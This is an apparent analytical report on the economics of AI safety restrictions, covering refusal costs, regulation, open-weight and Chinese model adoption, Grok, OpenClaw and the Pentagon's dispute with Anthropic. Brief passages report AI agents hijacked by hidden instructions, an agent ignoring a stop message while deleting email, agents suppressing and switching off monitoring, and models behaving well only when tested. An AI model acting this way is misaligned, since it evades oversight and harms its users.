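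The model may be too optimistic about how careful sellers will be. In the model, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. A real company whose product harms strangers may lose much less than they do.

Slower competition could also gradually reduce safety. Kokotajlo pointed out that at least one unaligned system will probably cut corners that aligned ones will not, and that even a small advantage can come to matter over a long contest on cost and performance. He added that the gains from cutting corners may be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would be a problem.

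### When markets reward care

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes when safety pays. If buyers know how safe each product is and prefer safer ones, unsafe products sell for less. Unsafe products can also damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits or new regulation. These consequences matter more to a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years.

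Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures make it hard for competition to push safety below a minimum level.

The paper gives several reasons to expect weaker pressures in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model directly, just as airline passengers cannot judge an aircraft's software. Developers and regulators may not be able to judge the model's safety either. A failure can also harm people who never bought the product, or cause more damage than the company could pay for.

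But the paper also suggests that being first is not always worth much. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so a company may lose little by waiting. Where being first matters, safety becomes a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all were careful but each has a reason to cut corners.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust between companies, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company when others cheat, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. An AI company's gain from cheating depends on how many customers it could win by dropping its restrictions.

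### How the market divides

The formula for the value of a task gives a rough answer. In the earlier invented example, both systems had a 95% success rate and the restricted one refused 5% of tasks. For buyers with costly errors, the restricted system was worth $61.75 per task and the unrestricted system $15. For buyers whose errors cost little, the restricted system was worth $84.55 and the unrestricted system $87.50. At equal prices, the restricted seller wins the buyers with costly errors and the unrestricted seller wins the others.

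The unrestricted seller can win the careful buyers too by making fewer errors. If its system succeeds at a share p of tasks and each error costs $1,500, the value of a task in dollars is

V = 100p − 1,500(1 − p) − 5 = 1,600p − 1,505

The unrestricted system's value per task reaches $61.75 when p is about 97.9%. At 98% it is worth $63, so it wins both groups through greater ability, without adding any restrictions.

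The restricted seller can improve its model as well, and the lead that its rival needs then shrinks.

| Success rate of the restricted system | Its value per task to careful buyers | Success rate at which the unrestricted system matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $61.75 | 97.9% |
| 98% | $78.85 | 99.0% |
| 99% | $84.55 | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | $89.68 | 99.7% |

If both systems improve at the same pace, careful buyers prefer the restricted one until the success rate reaches about 99.5%. Above that rate, they lose more from refusals than they save on errors. A seller can delay this by refusing fewer harmless tasks. If the restricted system refused only 1% of tasks, careful buyers would prefer it until about 99.9%. At the original 95% success rate, it would also be worth $88.11 to buyers whose errors are cheap, slightly more than its rival. The market divides in this example largely because the restricted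 system refuses so many tasks.

A careful buyer can also put the restricted system's limits on the unrestricted one. The unrestricted system's errors then cost $500 each instead of $1,500, the same as the restricted system's, but it still attempts every task. This makes it worth $65 per task before the cost of setting up the limits. If the setup costs less than $3.25 per task, the buyer should choose the unrestricted system even though its model is no better.

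Competition therefore mainly threatens restrictions that buyers would not choose for themselves, such as a block on questions about viruses.

### Serving careful buyers separately

One reply is that restricted sellers do not need the whole market. They could sell to hospitals and banks while less restricted rivals sold to everyone else.

A restricted seller that serves only careful buyers has less money to develop models, and much of the development cost stays the same however many customers it has. Suppose careful buyers have 100 million tasks a year, other buyers have 900 million and go to a less restricted rival, and each seller earns $5 per task before development costs. The restricted seller then has $500 million to spend on its next model, and the rival has $4.5 billion. The rival can probably use the extra money to reach the success rate at which careful buyers switch. Careful buyers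 may well be a small part of the real market, since so much business spending on AI goes to coding.

A company can avoid this problem by selling the same model to both groups with different limits, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. All its customers then help pay for the model. But it then competes for the less careful buyers with a less restricted product, so it is no longer an example of a restricted product winning the market.

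### Restricting only the most dangerous tasks

A seller could also limit the cost of safety by concentrating it on the few tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If a share f of tasks gets special treatment that costs m times as much as usual, the average extra cost is

f × (m − 1)

If one task in 1,000 costs 100 times as much as the others, the seller's average cost rises by only 9.9%. The extra money could pay for several independent checks or for a slower model that people can inspect more easily. Companies could route their agents' most dangerous actions through one heavily checked agent, much as they already give a few trusted employees access to bank accounts and have everyone else send them requests.

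This works only if the seller can tell which tasks are dangerous. A classifier that flags 2% of harmless requests, as in the earlier example, would send about 2% of tasks for special treatment. If each of those tasks cost 100 times the usual amount, the average cost per task would almost triple. A narrower filter costs less but misses more of the dangerous tasks, and somebody planning an attack can split the work into steps that look harmless.

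Buyers will pay for extra care when they would bear the cost of a failure themselves. Suppose a company uses an agent to move its main database, and a failure would cost it $200,000. If extra care lowers the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, it saves the company $1,800 on average, which more than justifies paying $500 for the task instead of $5.

If the treatment protects only third parties, the buyer gains nothing from it. A rival that skips it has about 9% lower costs and can charge less. This disadvantage is far smaller than the cost of applying the treatment to every task. A strong seller might survive it, but competition would still favour the rival.

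### Rules that bind every seller

A law can remove the rival's advantage by imposing the same restrictions on every seller. If all sellers had to refuse the same 5% of tasks, buyers whose errors cost little could no longer get the system worth $87.50 per task and would have to accept the restricted one, worth $84.55. Premise 5 would then be true because of the law, even though the restriction was no more valuable to those buyers than before.

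Dario Amodei has moved towards this solution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he said that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, but that the risks now also required slower progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea within hours. All four of the biggest laboratories had done so by the end of the day, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). This is consistent with a collective action problem, in which each company can slow down without falling behind only if the others do too.

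In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model (one of the most capable) or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test these models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
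- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Its rivals can use the time it loses to these delays. By early December, Congress had passed no new law.

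David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports his point about fixed costs. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $100 million.

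Lawmakers can exempt small companies. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes provisions that apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, though start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them extra compliance work. Exemptions also leave room for less restricted rivals. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. A threshold high enough to avoid burdening start-ups may exempt the sellers that most need regulating.

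Some people who favour regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued for regulation that does not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that slows every company could preserve the leader's advantage and still be good for the public, so the leader's motives do not determine whether the rule is good.

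### Why a safety company wants binding rules

Amodei is one of the best-known advocates of the commercial claim, but his proposals to require safety by law are evidence against its strongest version, that safety is always profitable. If it were, rivals would adopt it to make money, and Anthropic would have little need for a law that forced them to. Amodei also admits that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

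Customers play a fairly small part in his account of how safety spreads. Anthropic tries to start what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its responsible practices. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers.

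However, the proposals do not show that careful companies lose customers. Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that a single company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. That would be true even if the defector had only 1% of the market. A company could therefore believe that restrictions help it sell and still want a law to bind the few rivals that ignore them.

The proposals also cover very different restrictions from those buyers pay for. A bank can already ask its supplier for payment caps and logs, and it does not need Congress to require them from other banks' suppliers. The bank gains little from a 60-day wait before a developer uses a new model in its own research, and a rival developer that skips the wait can offer the bank a better model sooner.

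## How less restricted systems have sold

If dropping restrictions wins customers, the effect should already be visible in sales, because less restricted systems are already available. Businesses can download open-weight models and retrain them to stop refusing requests. Grok has looser content rules than its main rivals, companion apps offer conversations that most chatbots decline, and the American military has insisted on contracts in which the supplier sets no limits on lawful use. But these products also differ from their rivals in price, quality and age, so strong sales alone do not show that customers were paying for fewer limits.

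### Chinese open-weight models in American business

Once a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer cannot read the company's prompts, close its account or withdraw the model. In September 2026 a survey for Menlo Ventures questioned 400 American decision-makers, who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 89% of spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone took 61%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular Western model, took 7%.

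These are large shares of a small market. Menlo Ventures found that open models accounted for 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Price accounts for the difference. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, so one would expect open models' share of spending to be

(19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 4.2%

Usage of open models had reached about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At the average price, that was worth roughly $380 million a month, or $4.5 billion a year.

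Chinese models look far more dominant on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In the first full week of November, they handled 116 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens and exceeded American models' volume for the 28th week in a row, according to *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Their volume had nearly doubled in eight weeks, from 61.2 trillion tokens in a September week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

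OpenRouter is a poor sample of business demand, however. Its worldwide traffic is only about 6% of the total usage that Menlo's figures imply, and its users have chosen a service that makes switching models easy. Even so, its American business users have shifted toward Chinese models, which had 4.5% of their tokens in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week after 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46% (许, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*).

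### Price, control and refusals

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for Claude than for its staff. In June 2026 it made DeepSeek-V4 its default model. 凤凰网 reports that its bill fell by about 95%, while DeepSeek-V4 succeeded as often as Claude had and responded only slightly more slowly. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for all its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half, even though its usage kept growing. Coinbase moved routine work such as code review and document summaries away from OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

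Restrictions cannot explain why open models are so much cheaper than closed ones. The safeguard classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 increased computing use by 23.7%. Even if computing accounted for the whole price of a closed model, removing such classifiers would lower that price only from $0.70 to about $0.57 per million tokens, still more than four times the price of an open model. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from open models being smaller and sold at thinner margins. A company that sells restricted models could close some of the gap by offering a cheaper model with the same safeguards.

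Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told reporters that businesses increasingly wanted cheaper AI that they could control and customise themselves (quoted in 许). Companies can do this with an open model by training it further on their own work. But Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers did such training, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner, so only about 1% of developers did it alone. Cursor, a coding company, built on a Chinese open model with a partner's help.

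A bank might plausibly run a model on its own servers to keep custody of its data, but that motive cannot explain the OpenRouter figures, because that traffic passes through at least one other company. Continuity of supply may matter more than it used to. GLM 5.2 appeared in the same month that Anthropic had to withdraw Fable for nearly three weeks, and nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. Vercel, which helps developers build and run web applications, said that GLM 5.2 was the fastest-adopted model it had tracked in 2026. But performance and price alone may explain the model's popularity, since it came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of agents at a fifth of the cost.

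None of these companies said it switched to get fewer refusals, but fewer refusals do appear to matter to individual users. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that about half of open-model usage was role-play, in which the model acts as a character in a story. It suggested that looser content filters were part of the attraction. Chinese models have their own restrictions, particularly on political subjects, but these rarely affect an American who wants a romance story or a contract summary.

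### What government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) examined whether attackers could hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as an email. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents running leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or handed over users' login details. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

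Only the hijacking result gives a self-interested buyer a reason to avoid the model, because a hijacked agent harms the company that runs it, while help with a malicious request usually harms somebody else. Even that reason may not be strong enough. Suppose a cheaper model saves a company $0.50 on each of a million tasks a year, or $500,000 in total. Attackers succeed 60% of the time against the cheaper model and 5% of the time against the more expensive one, and each success costs the company $50,000. Each attempted attack costs an extra $27,500 on average with the cheaper model, so that model still saves money unless there are more than 18 attempts a year. If narrow permissions limit the damage to $5,000 per success, it saves money up to about 180 attempts a year.

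The models CAISI tested are now old, and newer ones may resist hijacking better. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to dominate, although that does not make its measurements wrong. Judging by the sales figures, buyers probably either do not know about such results or think their own tasks are safe enough. A company that summarises its own documents can reasonably think its task is safe enough.

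### Grok's looser rules and its sales

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk promoted Grok as less censored than its rivals. Its image generator had a "spicy" mode that produced partial nudity, and its companions included a flirtatious animated character.

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok often did so in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government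 condemned this for turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. xAI then stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, under pressure from governments more than from customers.

The revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes Grok's maker xAI, is a poor measure of Grok's commercial success because much of it comes from renting out computers. The segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*. Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, identifies Google and Anthropic as tenants. Anthropic alone had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. If it paid that amount throughout the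 quarter, the company best known for restricting its models supplied about half the segment's revenue. SpaceX also credited its purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, but did not disclose how much each contributed.

SpaceX's May prospectus didn't list separate revenue for Grok subscriptions or for businesses' direct access to the model, as the newsletter The Innovation Attorney points out, but subscriber numbers allow a rough estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that 1.9 million of Grok's 117 million users, or 1.6%, paid for it, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. At the standard plan's price of $30 a month, those subscribers would bring in about $680 million a year, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. This estimate leaves out the 4.4 million people who paid for X Premium, according to Social Media Today. X Premium includes some use of Grok,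 but people also buy it for other reasons.

Businesses have been slow to adopt Grok. Among Ramp's customers, its maker's share rose from 3% in June to 6.3% in October, compared with more than 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Grok entered the business market late, which partly explains the low share, and some of the recent growth may come from programmers who already used Cursor. Still, Grok's record is hard to reconcile with a strong version of either side's argument, because looser rules did not bring it a large business following, yet its share doubled despite a scandal that made headlines around the world.

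In September 2025 xAI agreed to provide Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each for 18 months. At that price, adoption is almost no evidence of how much they valued it. On 12 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks, even though Indonesia and Malaysia had banned it only days earlier.

### Companions and adult content

Consumers sometimes pay for features that a more restricted product blocks. Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend or partner, is an unusually clear example because the restriction changed while the rest of the product stayed much the same. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. Many users described grief at the change in their companions, and the protests were so strong that in March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The restriction had made the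 product less valuable to those customers.

Many people use companion apps, but they spend little. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 220 million downloads by July 2025 and expected the apps to earn about $120 million that year. Menlo estimated American business spending on AI in 2026 at $177 billion, more than 1,000 times as much. The Appfigures revenue estimate certainly understates the whole market, because it covers only Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple bans pornography, so the most explicit services sell through websites.

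Large companies have found this demand difficult to serve. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, after lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in October 2025 that verified adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed the feature, and the *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely. A company with hundreds of millions of users and customers in every industry has more to lose from a scandal than a small companion app does, and even the entire $120 million would add little to its revenue. Small specialists therefore serve most of this demand.

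### Personal agents with access to everything

OpenClaw shows demand for a different kind of freedom. It is a free, open-source agent with looser permissions than most commercial agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, at first under another name. Users install it on a computer, connect it to email, calendars and chat apps, and send it instructions by text message. It can run commands and keep working while they sleep. In early 2026 it became one of the fastest-growing projects ever on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

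OpenClaw had predictable security and control problems. Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons for it and found 341 malicious ones, many of which stole passwords. An AI safety researcher at Meta described running to her computer to stop the agent from deleting her email, because it kept going after she messaged it to stop. Meta and several other technology companies restricted the use of OpenClaw at work.

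OpenClaw gave users an assistant that could act across all their accounts, which cautious products did not yet do well. Many accepted broad permissions to get that ability. Others bought separate computers to run it on, which served as a sandbox. OpenClaw's adoption is therefore weak evidence that users do not value control.

OpenClaw also had no licence revenue, and much of what its users spent went to the companies whose models it ran on. Many users chose Claude, so an unrestricted agent can raise sales of a fairly restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting ordinary Claude subscriptions cover such use, partly because agents that ran all day used far more than the subscriptions were priced for. Other companies can also sell the limits that OpenClaw lacks. In March, Nvidia announced software that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with rules about what it may reach. Steinberger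 joined OpenAI in February to work on personal agents, so OpenAI evidently thought there was enough demand to offer them under its own name.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of War, as the American defence department now calls itself, is the clearest example of a buyer that rejected a seller's limits. In July 2025 it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million (AiSeek, *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review*, 2026) and similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but its contract still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

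In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports what followed, based on a court's account. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

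Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. If so, they had not hindered the department's daily work. The department objected that a supplier could decide what the armed forces may do. It wanted controllability, which a ban on certain missions reduces by giving Anthropic control over its customer.

The department had other AI suppliers. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of Grok in classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline that Anthropic had let pass. It also accepted lawful use, but said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons by citing existing laws and policies. It said its own safeguards would stay in place too. After criticism, OpenAI added explicit wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The department therefore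 bought from a seller that claimed much the same limits as Anthropic. The important difference may be that OpenAI tied its limits largely to rules the government writes, whereas Anthropic's would have held even if those rules changed.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, little more than one day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The designation was a much greater threat because it also affected defence contractors that used Claude. In March Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. He was trying to prove serious harm, so his estimate is probably towards the high end.

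Anthropic warns of lost revenue in general terms in its prospectus. It also says the dispute could spread to ordinary customers, who might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reports.

Anthropic also gained some goodwill. The day after the deadline, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The publicity almost certainly caused this, since no new model explains the timing. But free downloads bring in little revenue, and it is unclear how many of the new users kept using Claude and paid for it.

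In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. The September appeal concerned a parallel designation, which the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk under a 2018 purchasing law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues, among other things, that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires.

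The designation stands until the court acts, but two articles on the legal site Lawfare give Anthropic some hope. Frazier (2026) criticised the judges in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested that the law addressed other threats. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely. His 20 November article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

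Anthropic's prospectus describes political backlash over its position on safety as a continuing risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists possible consequences, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa obstacles for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said that regulators might enforce rules against it that they did not enforce against similar rivals, but that it would keep speaking out. The formula for the value of a task leaves out this risk of restriction. The risk comes from the seller's public positions, so better products do not reduce it.

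Anthropic also told investors how it expects to compete. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If Anthropic were confident that restrictions would protect its sales, it might have given them a larger part in the plan.

### Who pays for fewer limits

The groups that choose less restricted products spend very different amounts, and only some of them choose those products because of the missing restrictions.

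| Buyer | Product | Approximate spending | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses with routine, high-volume work | Open-weight models | $4.5 billion a year | Price |
| Grok subscribers | Grok | $0.7 billion a year | Unclear |
| Users of companion apps | Artificial friends and partners | $0.12 billion in 2025, app stores only | Content that other products refuse |
| The Department of War | Models for any lawful use | Up to $0.2 billion per supplier | Authority over how it uses them |

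American businesses meanwhile spent $122.7 billion on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to 观察者网. That total covers coding agents and other applications as well as model access, so it is not strictly comparable with the $4.5 billion for open models, but the difference is far too large for this to matter. Most of the money goes to sellers with substantial restrictions. Those sellers also have the best models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom 许 quotes, put the leading Chinese models six to nine months behind. None of these cases involves a less restricted seller with a model as good as Fable, which would be a much more serious test.

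Companies that avoid less restricted products do so mainly where a mistake would hurt them. Examples include the American banks that block outside agents from customers' accounts and the employers that restricted OpenClaw. But companies that are cautious about agents are not always as cautious about models. LaunchLemonade provides agents to companies in regulated industries, which one would expect to be the most loyal to careful suppliers. Claude and ChatGPT are the most popular models on its platform, but GLM 5.2 is already in the top five.

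## Which kinds of safety buyers pay for

Companies that avoid less restricted AI mostly do so to protect themselves. A bank blocks outside agents because it might have to refund a stolen deposit, and an employer restricts OpenClaw because the agent could leak company files. People who worry about AI disasters usually have other harms in mind, such as an epidemic that starts with a chatbot's advice, and a safety feature can sell well but do nothing to prevent those harms.

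How much a buyer will pay to prevent a failure depends on who it harms and whether the buyer can detect it. Harm to people other than the buyer and seller is external harm, and a product's price doesn't reflect it unless the law makes the buyer or seller pay for it. Here, a failure is visible if the buyer would notice it in ordinary use or could find it with a simple test, and hidden otherwise.

| | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
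|---|---|---|
| Harm to the buyer | An agent pays the wrong invoice | An agent leaks a confidential file |
| External harm | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | A model behaves well only when tested |

The commercial argument for safety is strongest for mistakes such as paying the wrong invoice, because the company loses its own money and finds out when the supplier it should have paid complains. If one agent makes two fewer such mistakes per 1,000 tasks than another, and each mistake costs $1,500, the better agent is worth $3 more per task.

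A leaked file also hurts the company, but the company may not learn of the leak for months, if ever. A company that discovers only one leak in five will probably think leaks are a fifth as common as they are, and will pay too little to prevent them.

A buyer could check whether a model helps with biological weapons by asking it, but the answer wouldn't matter to most businesses. A furniture shop, for example, gets the same work from the model either way. A laboratory may even pay to avoid a bioweapons safeguard, because Fable's biology block also stopped legitimate research.

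The argument is weakest for a model that behaves well only when tested. Neither the buyer nor the developer can easily tell it from a sound model, and the worst harm may fall on the public. In an example of related behaviour, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

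### The market for lemons

Hidden failures create a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). A lemon is a used car with faults that its owner knows about but buyers can't see. Buyers offer what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and buyers offer less.

In Akerlof's example, the market disappears completely. Suppose a car's quality x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its owner values it at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth this much to a buyer:

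1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

The cars on offer are worth only three-quarters of the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys one.

Unlike the owner of a used car, an AI developer chooses the quality of what it sells. Suppose a carefully made system costs $10 per task to provide and is worth $14 to a buyer, while a carelessly made one costs $7 and is worth $8. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay up to $6 more for the better system, which costs $3 more to provide. If they can't, and half the sellers are careful, they will pay at most $11 for either system. At that price, a careful seller earns $1 per task and a careless one $4, so a careful seller could quadruple its profit by quietly dropping its precautions. Once fewer than a third of sellers are careful, the price falls below $10 and the remaining careful sellers lose money.

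Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep markets working when buyers can't judge quality before they buy. A seller could guarantee to refund wrong payments, and a brand can earn trust if customers eventually discover its failures, but neither helps much with failures that nobody notices.

If companies had better information, they would pay to prevent leaks, but not to prevent harm to others. A furniture shop that knew exactly how much help a model gave to terrorists would still have no financial reason to pay for a safer one.

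### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Carmakers were arguing in the 1950s over whether safety sells. For its 1956 models, Ford introduced stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash, and it offered seat belts and dashboard padding as options. It set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. But Chevrolet took the lead in sales, and in late January Ford's management ordered its publicists to emphasise performance and styling instead. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

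Ronan (1979) disputed this in *Seat Belts*, a report for the US highway safety agency. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while that of General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, stayed at 50.8%. About 11% of buyers ordered seat belts and 45% ordered padding, compared with 4% who had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. In a survey of people who bought a 1956 Ford, 14% named safety as their most important reason.

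These figures show that some buyers wanted safety, though nearly nine in ten did without belts. They don't show that safety was profitable. Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so it earned nothing on them directly. Even if the campaign caused Ford's entire 0.8-point gain in market share, or roughly 49,000 cars, the company spent about $150 on safety advertising for each extra car.

Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected in a bad year. Ronan also relays the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's account that General Motors executives pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes put people off driving. If Nader was right, the campaign's end is poor evidence of what customers wanted. AI companies could have a similar motive, because advertising protection against a danger reminds customers that the danger exists.

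The market for seat belts also had a lemons problem. As demand grew, the number of manufacturers rose from about eight to 125. The magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, and 26 failed to meet minimum standards. Buckles broke and stitching tore, even on some belts that carmakers offered. Drivers couldn't see these flaws in a shop, so makers of strong belts had trouble proving that theirs were worth a higher price. The American Standards Association had tried to write a common standard, but dropped the project after the carmakers' association opposed it.

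### What crash-test ratings changed

Crash-test ratings later gave buyers some of the information they had lacked. The US government began publishing frontal crash-test results with 1979 models and converted them into star ratings in the 1990s. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, published its first ratings in 1997. Buyers could then easily compare how well cars protected their occupants without relying on manufacturers' advertisements.

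Carmakers advertised their good scores, and they redesigned models that scored badly. They evidently expected the ratings to affect sales, which fits Akerlof's theory. It is harder to establish how much more buyers paid for an extra star, because a redesigned car usually also differs in style, price and power.

Euro NCAP also tested how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, and for years it published that result as a separate rating. Buyers could see both ratings, but pedestrian protection improved much more slowly than occupant protection. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the two ratings into an overall rating with a minimum score for each part. To advertise five stars, a manufacturer then had to protect pedestrians as well, and its customers paid for that protection whether or not they valued it.

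The most useful part of the car-safety precedent for AI is the difference in who benefits. Seat belts and padding protect the person who buys the car, whereas AI safeguards against biological weapons protect strangers. Publishing separate scores for an AI system's reliability and its weapons safeguards would probably do little for those strangers. If a system had to pass both tests to earn a single certificate, demand for reliable agents could help pay for the weapons safeguards, but only if buyers wanted the certificate enough to cover the extra cost.

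### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Crash tests measure something close to what drivers care about, but many AI safety tests are less direct. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed safety benchmark scores across dozens of models and found that many correlated strongly with the models' general abilities and the amount of computing used to train them. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

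Suppose the correlation between a safety score and general ability is 0.9. Squaring it gives 0.81, so differences in ability could account for 81% of the variation in safety scores. A buyer who pays extra for the model with the highest safety score may be paying mostly for ability.

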